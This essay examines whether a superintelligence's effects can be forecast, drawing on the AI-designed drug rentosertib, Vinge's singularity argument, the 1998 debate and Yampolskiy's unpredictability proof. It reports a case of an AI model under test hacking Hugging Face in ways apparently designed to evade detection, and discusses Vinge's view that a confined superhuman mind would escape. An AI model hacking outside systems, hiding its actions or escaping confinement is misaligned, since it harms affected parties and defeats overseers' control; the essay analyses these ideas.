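# Forecasting the Effects of a Superintelligence Whose Intelligence Cannot Be Observed Directly

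## What it means to know an intelligence by its effects

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Its effects on the world are hard to forecast partly because nobody can observe intelligence directly. We have to infer it, as a teacher does from a pupil's answers or an engineer does from a program's performance. Some people also believe that we could never understand a mind far above ours and could know it only by its effects on human lives. If they are right, it is hard to see what a forecast could be based on, since it has to be made before those effects arrive.

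The word "effects" is broad, so it helps to divide it into a chain of five links. A system's internal workings are the numbers it learned in training and the computation it runs with them. Its capabilities are what it can do when it tries and has the means, whether or not anyone uses them. Its actions are what it actually does. Outcomes are the state of the world that those actions bring about, and effects on people are the part of that state that changes human lives. Each link depends partly on the one before it and partly on things outside the system. For example, a capable system may never be used, and an outcome may not affect anyone.

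### One drug, followed through the chain

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and commonly kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the drug itself.

The company's engineers see the most. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how they fed a system called PandaOmics molecular data from patients' tissue, networks of known biological interactions, and text from papers, trials and grant applications. Several models each used their own inputs to rank genes. The team combined the scores and kept only kinases (a family of enzymes) that were fairly novel as targets and that a small molecule could reach. TNIK, a kinase that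 nobody had studied as a treatment target in IPF, ranked first. The engineers then broke down the scores in what they call a transparency analysis, and found TNIK closely tied to genes and processes that biologists already associated with fibrosis. They could see, up to a point, which connections raised TNIK's rank, but they could not tell from the scores whether blocking it would help anyone.

They checked capability separately, with a "time machine" test. They trained the models only on data from before a certain date and looked at whether the models picked out targets that drug companies later took up. The test is clever but slightly odd, because it measures how well the system anticipates the industry's interests, and Ren and colleagues point out that earlier targets in IPF failed to yield effective therapies.

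The system produced only a ranked list and then, through a second program called Chemistry42, molecular structures designed to fit a pocket in TNIK. The team had compounds made and tested. The first series bound TNIK tightly, but the compounds dissolved poorly and liver preparations cleared them too fast. Further optimisation produced rentosertib, roughly 18 months after target discovery began. It reduced fibrosis in mice and rats and was tolerable in a first trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

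A regulator can do its job without seeing most of this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its thinking in a 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists as not yet final. The draft covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it expressly excludes AI in drug discovery. Pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* explains that discovery comes well before any regulatory decision. But where a model's output is part of the evidence, for instance where it reduces the number of animal studies, the FDA wants a description of the model, its data and its training. That seems a sensible place to draw the line. A regulator can ignore the inside of a system only if the system's product is independently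 tested before it reaches patients.

The drug's effect on patients, the last link in the chain, also has to be inferred by comparing groups. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports a trial in which 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Lung capacity, measured as the air a person can force out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The figures are the company's own and come from secondary and exploratory analyses, with about 18 patients in each group. A patient who breathed a little more easily could not have known whether the drug was the reason, because the trial was double-blind, patients stayed on their usual medicines, and untreated IPF runs a highly inconsistent course.

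Some effects will go unnoticed. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the adverse events in the same trial. About 53 of the 71 patients took the drug. If it also caused some other harm in one patient in a hundred, the chance that none of the 53 would show it is 0.99^53, or about 59%. Other effects, such as the changes in the lungs of laboratory rats, never reach a patient. Anyone who studied only the effects on people would miss the hidden harm and most of what the project did.

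Effects on people also come last. According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico settled on TNIK at the end of 2019 and is now starting a trial in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the early work, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The company expects initial results by December 2029 and, if all goes well, approval in September 2030.

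### Superintelligence and transformative AI

The two terms that dominate forecasts of advanced AI belong to different links of this chain. The older comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the passage, in which Good argues that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

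The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the idea its current name. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the ablest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves open what the superintelligence consists of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and they do worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest.

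All of these definitions concern ability and set no condition about what happens to people. They also require breadth, so a program that only outperformed every biologist at ranking genes would not qualify. Computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year, as MIRI notes, but they are still far from surpassing them in virtually everything. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* described superintelligence as hypothetical and not yet achieved. Two experts interviewed by CBS disagreed about how close it is, though neither claimed that anyone had achieved it. Max Tegmark of MIT thinks we are getting very close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute finds today's systems "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans.

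Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry distinguishes "superintelligent", which refers to what an AI can do, from "transformative", which refers to its effect on humanity's well-being. The bar for transformative AI is high, but Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky was writing, later found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was already widespread.

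In practice, "transformative AI" is not always defined purely by its consequences. Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that includes a test of ability, under which AI counts as transformative if it is *capable* of doing, at roughly human cost, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs. He concedes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four published definitions, one of which requires only that AI go beyond a narrow task and fall short of superintelligence. There is also disagreement about whether consequences are a good basis for a definition at all.

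Still, AI could transform society without being superintelligent. It could bring about a dramatic leap in surveillance, to take one of Karnofsky's examples, while remaining worse than people at most things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a similar point with nuclear weapons, which have few economic uses but permanently changed war and diplomacy. A superintelligence might also transform nothing if its makers never allowed it to act. So a social upheaval would not prove that a superintelligence caused it, and we could not determine how a system will affect people's lives just by proving that it is superintelligent.

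### What "known only through its effects" can mean

People who say that we know an intelligence only through its effects may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

On the mildest reading, we infer the intelligence of any mind, human or machine, from its behaviour. Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention as a proposal for evaluating machine behaviour relative to humans, applies this approach to computers, and modern tests of ability do much the same. "Effects" here means anything a mind does that others can observe, including an exam answer that has no further consequences.

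A more practical claim is that outsiders usually see only a system's outputs, because the developer keeps the rest private. This is true of much AI, but it is an arrangement between people, who can change it. Insilico's engineers could examine what made up their scores, and they published some of what they found. The FDA can ask for details of a model that supplies evidence.

The strongest claim is that humans cannot understand a superior mind and can know only its impact on us. Good came close to saying this when he predicted that the intelligence explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way," a line quoted in the collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put it more sharply in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which describes the "Singularity" as the point at which superhuman intellect forces us to discard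 our old models. Taken strictly, that would make the Singularity a prediction horizon, a point in time beyond which nobody can forecast anything useful. Many warnings about AI make a weaker claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in a post quoted by CBS News that future AIs will be "much smarter and harder to understand", which allows that we might understand them in part.

The mildest claim, that we only ever judge minds by their behaviour, does not imply the strongest, that we could know nothing of a superintelligence except what it does to us. The mildest claim applies to all minds, so it gives no reason to single out those more intelligent than ours. People learn enough from behaviour to choose colleagues and teach children, and our reliance on such inference is no reason to think that it stops working at some level of intelligence.

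To reach the strong conclusion, one would have to add that the inference does break down for minds far enough above ours, and that no other evidence, such as a look at the internal workings, can make up for the loss. One would also have to explain why we could still assess a mind's impact on us when we could no longer assess anything else about it, and this step looks the weakest. With rentosertib, the impact on patients is the hardest thing to assess. Chemists could examine the ranked list, the molecule's structure and its binding strength years earlier, even if they could not have come up with TNIK themselves. A system may also hide its effects. CBS News cites the recent case in which an AI model under test at OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face as an example of AI agents acting in ways that appear designed to evade detection.

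A defender of the strong claim can fairly reply that people can check a product without understanding its maker. Chemists might confirm that a molecule binds but never understand why a superintelligence chose it over a thousand others. That may well turn out to be true, but it shows only that we might fail to follow a superintelligence's reasons. We could still know what it had produced, how often its products worked, and a good deal about what it could do.

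To outsiders, a mind that nobody could understand looks much the same as a system whose owner restricts access to it. One way to tell the two apart is to give competent outsiders the system's files. If they then learn something new about what the system can do, lack of access was at least part of the obstacle.

### From effects to the mind, and from the mind to its effects

The backward question is what sort of mind produced a given set of effects, and the forward question is what effects a mind will have, given the mind itself or whatever we know about it.

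If the large rentosertib trial succeeds, that will be only limited evidence of the AI's ability. The system may have been good or lucky, and people did some of the work. They restricted the search to kinases before TNIK came out on top, and they kept working on the compounds when the first ones disappointed. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong system produces a successful drug in 10% of its programmes and a mediocre one in 5%. A single success would then only double the odds that the system is strong. We could judge it better from a longer record that included its failures. Insilico Medicine reports 31 preclinical candidates so far, of which 13 have been cleared for human trials and rentosertib is the first to reach phase III.

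Attempts to answer the forward question fail in other ways. Even if we knew exactly how PandaOmics scored TNIK, we would not know how human lungs will respond, how fast patients will enrol or what regulators will decide. Ren and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong target often leads to failure in phase II trials, years later. A system with the same internal workings could therefore end up helping thousands of people or nobody.

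The difference between the backward question and the forward one matters a great deal for forecasting. "We know it only by its effects" answers the backward question. Applied to the forward question, it would leave a forecaster without evidence, because the effects have not happened yet. A forecaster who accepted no other evidence would not recognise transformative AI until the transformation was under way, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hold that change on that scale is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will and the resources.

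But we can sometimes predict an intelligence's effects without first inferring how intelligent it is. For example, we can predict that the phase III trial cannot deliver its full results until the last patient has completed 52 weeks, however clever PandaOmics is. That limit comes from the trial's design, and it would be the same if a superintelligence had designed the drug.

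## Vinge's claim that prediction stops, and the limits of human understanding

The strong claim that people could know a superintelligence only by its impact on them needs a reason why ordinary inference would fail for minds far more intelligent than ours. Vernor Vinge made the best-known attempt to give one in a 1993 essay. Some readers concluded from it that nobody can say anything about the world after superintelligence, though Vinge was never quite that sure.

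### The argument of 1993

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) lists four routes to an intelligence greater than ours. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. People might work so closely with their machines that they could reasonably be called superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Whichever came first, the new minds would drive progress, and Vinge saw no reason why they would not create even more intelligent minds in even less time.

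Vinge draws an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a world as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

He never sets the argument out in steps, but a reconstruction might look like this:

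1. If technical progress continues, people will create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will take over the work of progress and build better minds still.
3. The best of them will differ from us as we differ from other animals, and not only in speed.
4. An animal cannot understand or predict what humans do.
5. What happens to the world from then on will depend mostly on what the new minds do.

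Therefore we can neither understand nor predict what happens to the world from then on.

Vinge argues for the first three premises and largely leaves the reader to supply the other two. The fourth is the most important, since without it the premises would imply a very strange future but not an unpredictable one.

The third premise relies on Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is one like ours that runs faster. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each of the masters' days would give a prisoner about 2,700 years to think, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out. Strong superhumanity is more than speed, though he admits it is hard to say what it would be like. He illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running very fast, and doubts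 that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thinks our best guesses about the world after the Singularity should start from strong superhumanity.

The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for everything a lesser mind lacks, but it does not show that abilities exist as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's. Perhaps dogs lack something that a mind either has or doesn't have, and humans already have it.

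The phrase "an opaque wall across the future" comes from a passage about science-fiction writers. Vinge says they could once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. He had run into the problem himself, as he recounted elsewhere but not in the 1993 essay. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. Vinge wanted to follow it with a story about the first human whose intelligence is amplified in the same way, but the editor, John W. Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

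Campbell may well have been right about fiction, since a novelist has to supply the character's plans and words. But a forecaster can often predict an outcome without knowing them. For example, most people know that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, even though they could not write out the game.

Accounts of Vinge's 1993 essay often include a comparison to a black hole. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* mentions it alongside the essay, as well as a comparison between humans and goldfish, but neither is in the essay. The black hole comparison reportedly comes from a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity."

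The comparison with a black hole can be read in two ways. A black hole's edge is a horizon, and no signal from behind it reaches an observer outside. If the Singularity were like that, no amount of cleverness would help a forecaster. The singularity proper is at the centre, where the equations of general relativity stop giving sensible answers. That is a problem with the theory, which physicists hope to replace with a better one. In 1998 Vinge accepted the phrase "prediction horizon" for what he meant, but he explained it in the second way, as "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. That explanation gives forecasters a reason to look for a better model, but not to stop forecasting.

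### What Vinge predicted anyway

Vinge made his most sweeping statement in 1995, when he told Kevin Kelly of *Wired* that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point." The Elon/Pew Predictions Database records the quotation, and several of his critics focused on it.

Vinge made many forecasts even though he thought the future unknowable. Some concern the approach to the Singularity, so they do not conflict with his claim that prediction stops there. He gave a range of dates for it and expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work. Other forecasts describe the world after the Singularity. He thought that strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at widely varying bandwidths, and he wondered what would happen when pieces of a self could be merged or copied. He expected plenty of uses for machines of merely human ability, some of which would do only signal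 processing. He also considered human extinction possible and thought that some notions of ethics would still apply.

He could reply that these were only guesses. He writes in the essay that he has "only analogies to point to" for the period just after the event, and he later joked that he had no business speculating about it. But his case against safety measures needs more than a guess. Vinge calls physical confinement "intrinsically impractical" because he expects a superhuman prisoner to find a way out. He also argues that rules strict enough to restrain a machine would make it less able than unrestrained ones, so competition would favour the dangerous models. Both are predictions about superhuman minds and the people around them. If nobody could predict anything about such minds, nobody could know that confinement would fail.

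### The replies of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea examined more carefully. He asked 34 people to comment on it, and 13 did, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list.

Bostrom complained that the term "the singularity" covered at least three different ideas, which he called Verticality (progress becomes almost vertically fast), Superintelligence, and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but one could be true without the others. If superintelligence arrived and progress shot up, but people could still predict a fair amount, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom thought the choice between these descriptions was purely verbal. He still regretted that some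 people had included Unpredictability in the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking further.

He also pointed out that Unpredictability is a strong claim. It means that we could not gain knowledge of the world after the Singularity, not just that we have little now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to influence how the Singularity goes, since they could not anticipate the effects of any present choice.

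Someone who believes Unpredictability cannot consistently recommend one design for a superintelligence over another on the ground that the results will be better. This does not refute Unpredictability, because a belief can be paralysing and still be true. Such a person could still care about the years before the event, and perhaps try to postpone it. Vinge himself wanted more than that. He wrote that humans are the initiators and can set the initial conditions so that things happen in ways "less inimical than others", although he was unsure which nudge would be right. Very little knowledge is needed to restore a reason to act. A forecaster who could say only that a good outcome was 51% likely with one design and 50% likely with another would have grounds to choose the first.

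The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" means. He argued that we can predict without being certain, as long as we do not give every possible future the same probability. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain who would win, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton over Dole, so the result was fairly predictable.

By Nielsen's standard, a true prediction horizon would be a date after which all possible outcomes look equally likely. This view is hard to hold consistently. Suppose that someone who claims total ignorance gives human survival and human extinction a probability of 50% each. Survival could mean that people remain in charge or that machines are in charge. If those two outcomes and extinction are equally likely, the probability of extinction is only 33%. Ignorance gives no reason to prefer either answer, so a strict believer in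 the horizon would have to refuse to give probabilities at all. Few people who worry about superintelligence are willing to do that, because worrying means judging that some bad outcomes are reasonably likely.

Nielsen and Bostrom both gave examples of things that should stay predictable, from physics, computation and economic rationality. But Nielsen was unsure whether we could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast. When people ask how AI will affect their lives, much of what they want to know is about those institutions.

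Hanson expected the usual fog over the future, perhaps somewhat thicker, rather than a sharp horizon. In a fog we can still make out large shapes without the details, and we see nearby things more clearly than distant ones. He noted that Vinge had used present-day concepts of mind to work out how strange future minds might be, which Vinge could not have done if those concepts were useless beyond the horizon. Hanson also thought that many capable people had stopped thinking past a certain point because of the word "unknowable", and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying.

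### How much Vinge conceded

Vinge conceded a lot in his reply to Hanson. He distinguished a mild claim, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable, from a strong claim, that superhumans would be unknowable. He called the mild claim "still very credible." His intuition also favoured the strong claim, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He added that some of his supporting points depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems. Relying on such assumptions is awkward for the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

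Vinge had also begun to take seriously a more moderate picture of a superhuman mind. In humans, self-awareness is probably a small part of what the brain does. A superhuman mind might be similar, with a conscious part no deeper than ours and a far larger unconscious part. Dealing with it would be rather like dealing with a person who has extraordinarily good intuition. We might follow its decisions quite well but have no idea where its best ideas came from.

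Vinge also thought people might not recognise a superintelligence as an intelligence at all, and might take it for just another force of nature. This creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to know a superintelligence by its effects, because people would feel those effects without learning that a mind caused them.

Vinge said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the transition were gradual it would be "a matter of life and death" to do so. He imagined several futures and asked what early symptoms each would show. In one, there is no Singularity because software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness, and progress would soon feel slow. The early symptom would be a series of painful failures in large computing projects. Vinge wanted to explore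 what the world would look like if this rule were true, without claiming that it was.

Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a follow-up message to the email list, summarizes his position in two claims. The first is that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence. The second is that this intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past," which is a much weaker claim than saying they would be "completely unknowable."

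Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought that the main disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that a billion years could produce descendants we can barely imagine, but Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. If Hanson is right, part of the limit Vinge claimed comes from the speed of change rather than from superior minds. Nobody expects to forecast life a billion years from now, and if change sped up enough, forecasting a few years ahead would be just as hard.

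The debate ended in some frustration. Vinge wrote that his two points left the form of the post-human environment entirely open. Hanson said "Uncle" in a reply also titled *Singularity*. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept in mind to keep a discussion focused.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who contributed to the symposium as an enthusiast, later sorted views of the Singularity into three schools. His 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* gives each school a core claim and a strong claim. The Accelerating Change school, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves from which we can date future inventions. The Event Horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than earlier technology did. Its strong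 claim is that the future after them is absolutely unpredictable, because we would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. The Intelligence Explosion school goes back to Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines, and its strong claim is that this feedback produces a huge and rapid jump in intelligence.

Yudkowsky observes that the schools' core claims are compatible, but their stronger claims tend to conflict. For example, nobody can consistently claim to predict the inventions of the decades after superintelligence by extrapolating a curve while also holding that nothing after superintelligence is predictable. People who combine one school's confident forecasts with another's claim that the future is unknowable are making an argument that neither school would accept.

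### Goldfish and ants

The fourth premise of Vinge's argument depends on comparisons with animals. His essay mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, but the critics of 1998 argued mostly about a harsher comparison, in which humans understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand humans.

Hanson disputed the idea that minds fall on a single scale, with each unable to understand anything a few levels above it. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract comprehension of anything, whereas humans have a general language in which they can state and reason about an enormous range of claims. Whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another should then depend on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds, and humans far exceed fish in both. Hanson added that groups of people already understand things and run systems that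 are too complex for any one member.

Finney (1998), writing on the same email list, granted the comparison but did not think it proved the point. Ants can predict some of what humans do. Even if we were like ants to the minds that come after us, we might predict the parts of their behaviour that are simple enough for us to understand.

This argument refutes the claim of *total* unpredictability, since one correct prediction by one ant is enough. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen to people. A goldfish can learn that a figure beside the tank means food, but it can't foresee that its owner is about to move house and give the tank away. Ants may likewise predict the crumbs but not the building site. If a superintelligence were that far above us, we might be able to predict only routine things and miss the ones that determine whether we survive.

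But the comparison leaves out a large difference, which is that ants played no part in designing humans. Bostrom pointed out that people would create the first superintelligences or become them, and so should be in a position to influence what those systems value. Engineers would also have records of how they built the system, which no animal has had about us.

### Is there a ceiling on human understanding?

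The philosopher Colin McGinn stated the idea of a limit to human understanding most precisely in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the electron. McGinn argues that ours is closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. We cannot find that property by introspection, which does not show us the brain, or by observing the brain, which does not show us consciousness. In his view, the property would be as natural as an electron, but our kind of mind could not understand it.

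If McGinn is right that humans are cognitively closed to the explanation of consciousness, other problems are probably closed to us too. But closure is hard to diagnose, because centuries of failure look much the same whether a problem is closed to us or merely hard. Closure also doesn't rule out prediction. Anaesthetists cannot explain how a brain produces consciousness, yet they can predict very reliably that a certain dose of a drug will suspend it. Similarly, people might never understand how a superintelligence thinks and still learn what usually follows when they give it a certain kind of task.

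Memory and time are less mysterious limits on human understanding. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 44 million words in a year. At that rate, an argument a trillion words long would take nearly 23,000 years to read, even if every step were easy. As Hanson's point about groups suggests, 23,000 readers could divide it up and finish in a year. But each would understand only one part, and it is not obvious that anyone would understand the whole argument.

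The physicist David Deutsch argues that only memory and time limit what people can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. The idea is modeled on the universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can, given enough memory and time. A superintelligence might have far more of both, but technology could give us more too. In Vinge's terms, Deutsch accepts weak superhumanity and rejects the strong kind. Damien Sullivan made a similar case in the 1998 symposium. He compared the likely difference between us and a superior mind to that between an old computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and a newer one with 16 megabytes. He thought a difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch.

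However, someone can run a program without understanding it. A patient clerk with enough paper could carry out the steps of any program by hand and never learn what it was for. Deutsch must therefore also assume that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything that can be explained. The success of science supports this assumption to some extent, but if there were explanations we could not form, we would probably not have noticed that they were missing.

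This dispute matters less for forecasting than it may seem. Even if Deutsch is right and we could eventually understand every thought of a mind that did 2,700 years of thinking in a day, we would understand most of them only long after the mind had acted. If McGinn is right and we could never understand some of its thoughts, we might still predict a fair amount from its record.

### Inventing, recognising and understanding

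When people say that a superior mind's ideas would be beyond us, they may mean that we could not have invented them, that we could not tell whether they work, or that we could not understand them even after a good explanation. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Most people could not have invented the bicycle, but they can see that it works and understand an explanation of the gears.

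Chess offers a rare experiment on this, because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself to play far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in the program's network that human players did not already have. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to a consistent way of playing, and kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

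The grandmasters had not found these ideas in a lifetime of chess, yet they could learn something of them from examples. That counts against the view that we cannot understand what we fail to invent. But the study was small, and practice alone may account for some of the improvement. A more important limitation is that the team had discarded ideas that the weaker program could not learn, so we cannot infer from the result what share of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could absorb.

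The difference between recognizing a correct result and understanding it is clearer in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules. The check doesn't require anyone to understand why the theorem is true. AI systems can already write such proofs, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did in 2024 for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. If a proof passes the check, mathematicians can rely on the theorem as formally stated before any of them understands the argument.

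They do have to read the theorem itself. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. An expert can usually check this for a theorem about numbers by reading it carefully. A superintelligence might also prove that a plan would leave everyone better off, given a certain model of the economy and definition of "better off". Even if people trusted every step of the proof, they would still have to find out whether the model was accurate and whether the definition captured what they cared about.

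## Predicting the result without predicting the actions

Vinge relied on analogies with animals when he claimed that we cannot predict minds above our own. Later writers relied on a narrower form of the Event Horizon school's argument, that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do without being just as smart. This is now known as Vinge's Principle. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online wiki on AI alignment, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers therefore had to give up knowing its moves in advance to build a program that played better than they did.

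The principle is about actions. As with the grandmaster and the beginner, we may still be able to predict where those actions lead.

### Yampolskiy's proof, line by line

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the principle into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof takes one paragraph and works by contradiction:

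1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

In the first line of the proof, "accurately" has to mean exactly and every time, since that is what Yampolskiy wants to rule out. The proof does not exclude weaker kinds of prediction, such as predicting 99 decisions out of 100 or giving sensible probabilities for all of them. Yampolskiy accepts this, and writes that unpredictability does not make better-than-random statistical analysis impossible.

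If the first line means only that a person can predict *some* decisions, the second line no longer follows. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes himself as a weak chess player. He can still predict that Kasparov will not make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn, if Kasparov has any alternative. That prediction is reliable, but it does not let Yudkowsky play like Kasparov. Predictions can also arrive too late to use. An analyst who needs a year to work out what a system would do could not have made the same decision in the minute the system took.

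The third line of the proof does not account for copying. Someone with a system's files could run a copy on the same input, with the same random numbers, and read off the decision. Similarly, a weak chess player who secretly gets moves from a program makes the same decisions as the program without having its skill. Yampolskiy could answer that the copy makes the prediction and the person only reads it. That seems right, and it means the proof still holds for people without tools, but forecasters are allowed tools. The more serious difficulties are practical. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, including the world's responses to the system's earlier actions, and a copy that can act in the world may do harm during the trial run.

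The fourth line is true by definition, but a mind can be smarter overall without making better decisions in every domain. In noughts and crosses, if the first player takes a corner, the second must take the centre, or the first player can force a win. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid losing would take the centre, and many children could predict that move. Arbital allows for this exception in domains simple and closed enough that people already know the best play.

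An unaided person very likely cannot predict every decision of a superintelligence exactly, but people cannot do this for much less impressive minds either. Parents cannot predict a toddler's next ten actions, and a chess player cannot predict the next ten moves of an equally strong opponent. Yudkowsky points out that to predict an opponent's exact moves, he would also have to predict the opponent's mistakes, which is a problem of psychology and not of chess.

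### Two results about programs

Yampolskiy supports his case with two ideas from the theory of computation. One is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "done". If one could, we could take any program, suppress its output, add an instruction to print "done" when it finishes, and use the checker to determine whether the original program ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine that for every program.

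The theorem still allows a method that works for every program anyone builds and fails only on strange ones. It also applies only when running time is unlimited. Deep Blue, for example, had to move before its clock ran out. If a program must stop within an hour, we can find out what it prints on a given input by running it for an hour. The theorem applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, so it cannot explain why a superintelligence would be harder to predict than a spreadsheet.

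Yampolskiy's other idea is computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to go through all million steps. Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Some very simple rules produce patterns that look random, and nobody has found a shortcut for predicting them.

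But Yampolskiy also quotes a result that limits this point. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some irreducible systems become predictable at a coarser scale. They grouped the cells into blocks, kept only some of the information about each block, and looked for a simpler rule that governed the blocks.

Rule 146, in Wolfram's numbering, shows how this can work. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns white. The resulting pattern looks disordered, but trying the alternatives shows that three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier. Likewise, those five must come from seven a step before, and the seven from nine.

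We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and track only whether each block is entirely black. After three steps, a block is entirely black exactly when it and the blocks on either side were entirely black at the start. The same rule applies to every three steps, so after 3,000 steps a block is entirely black exactly when it and the 1,000 blocks on each side were entirely black at the start. We can check this from the first row without running any of the steps.

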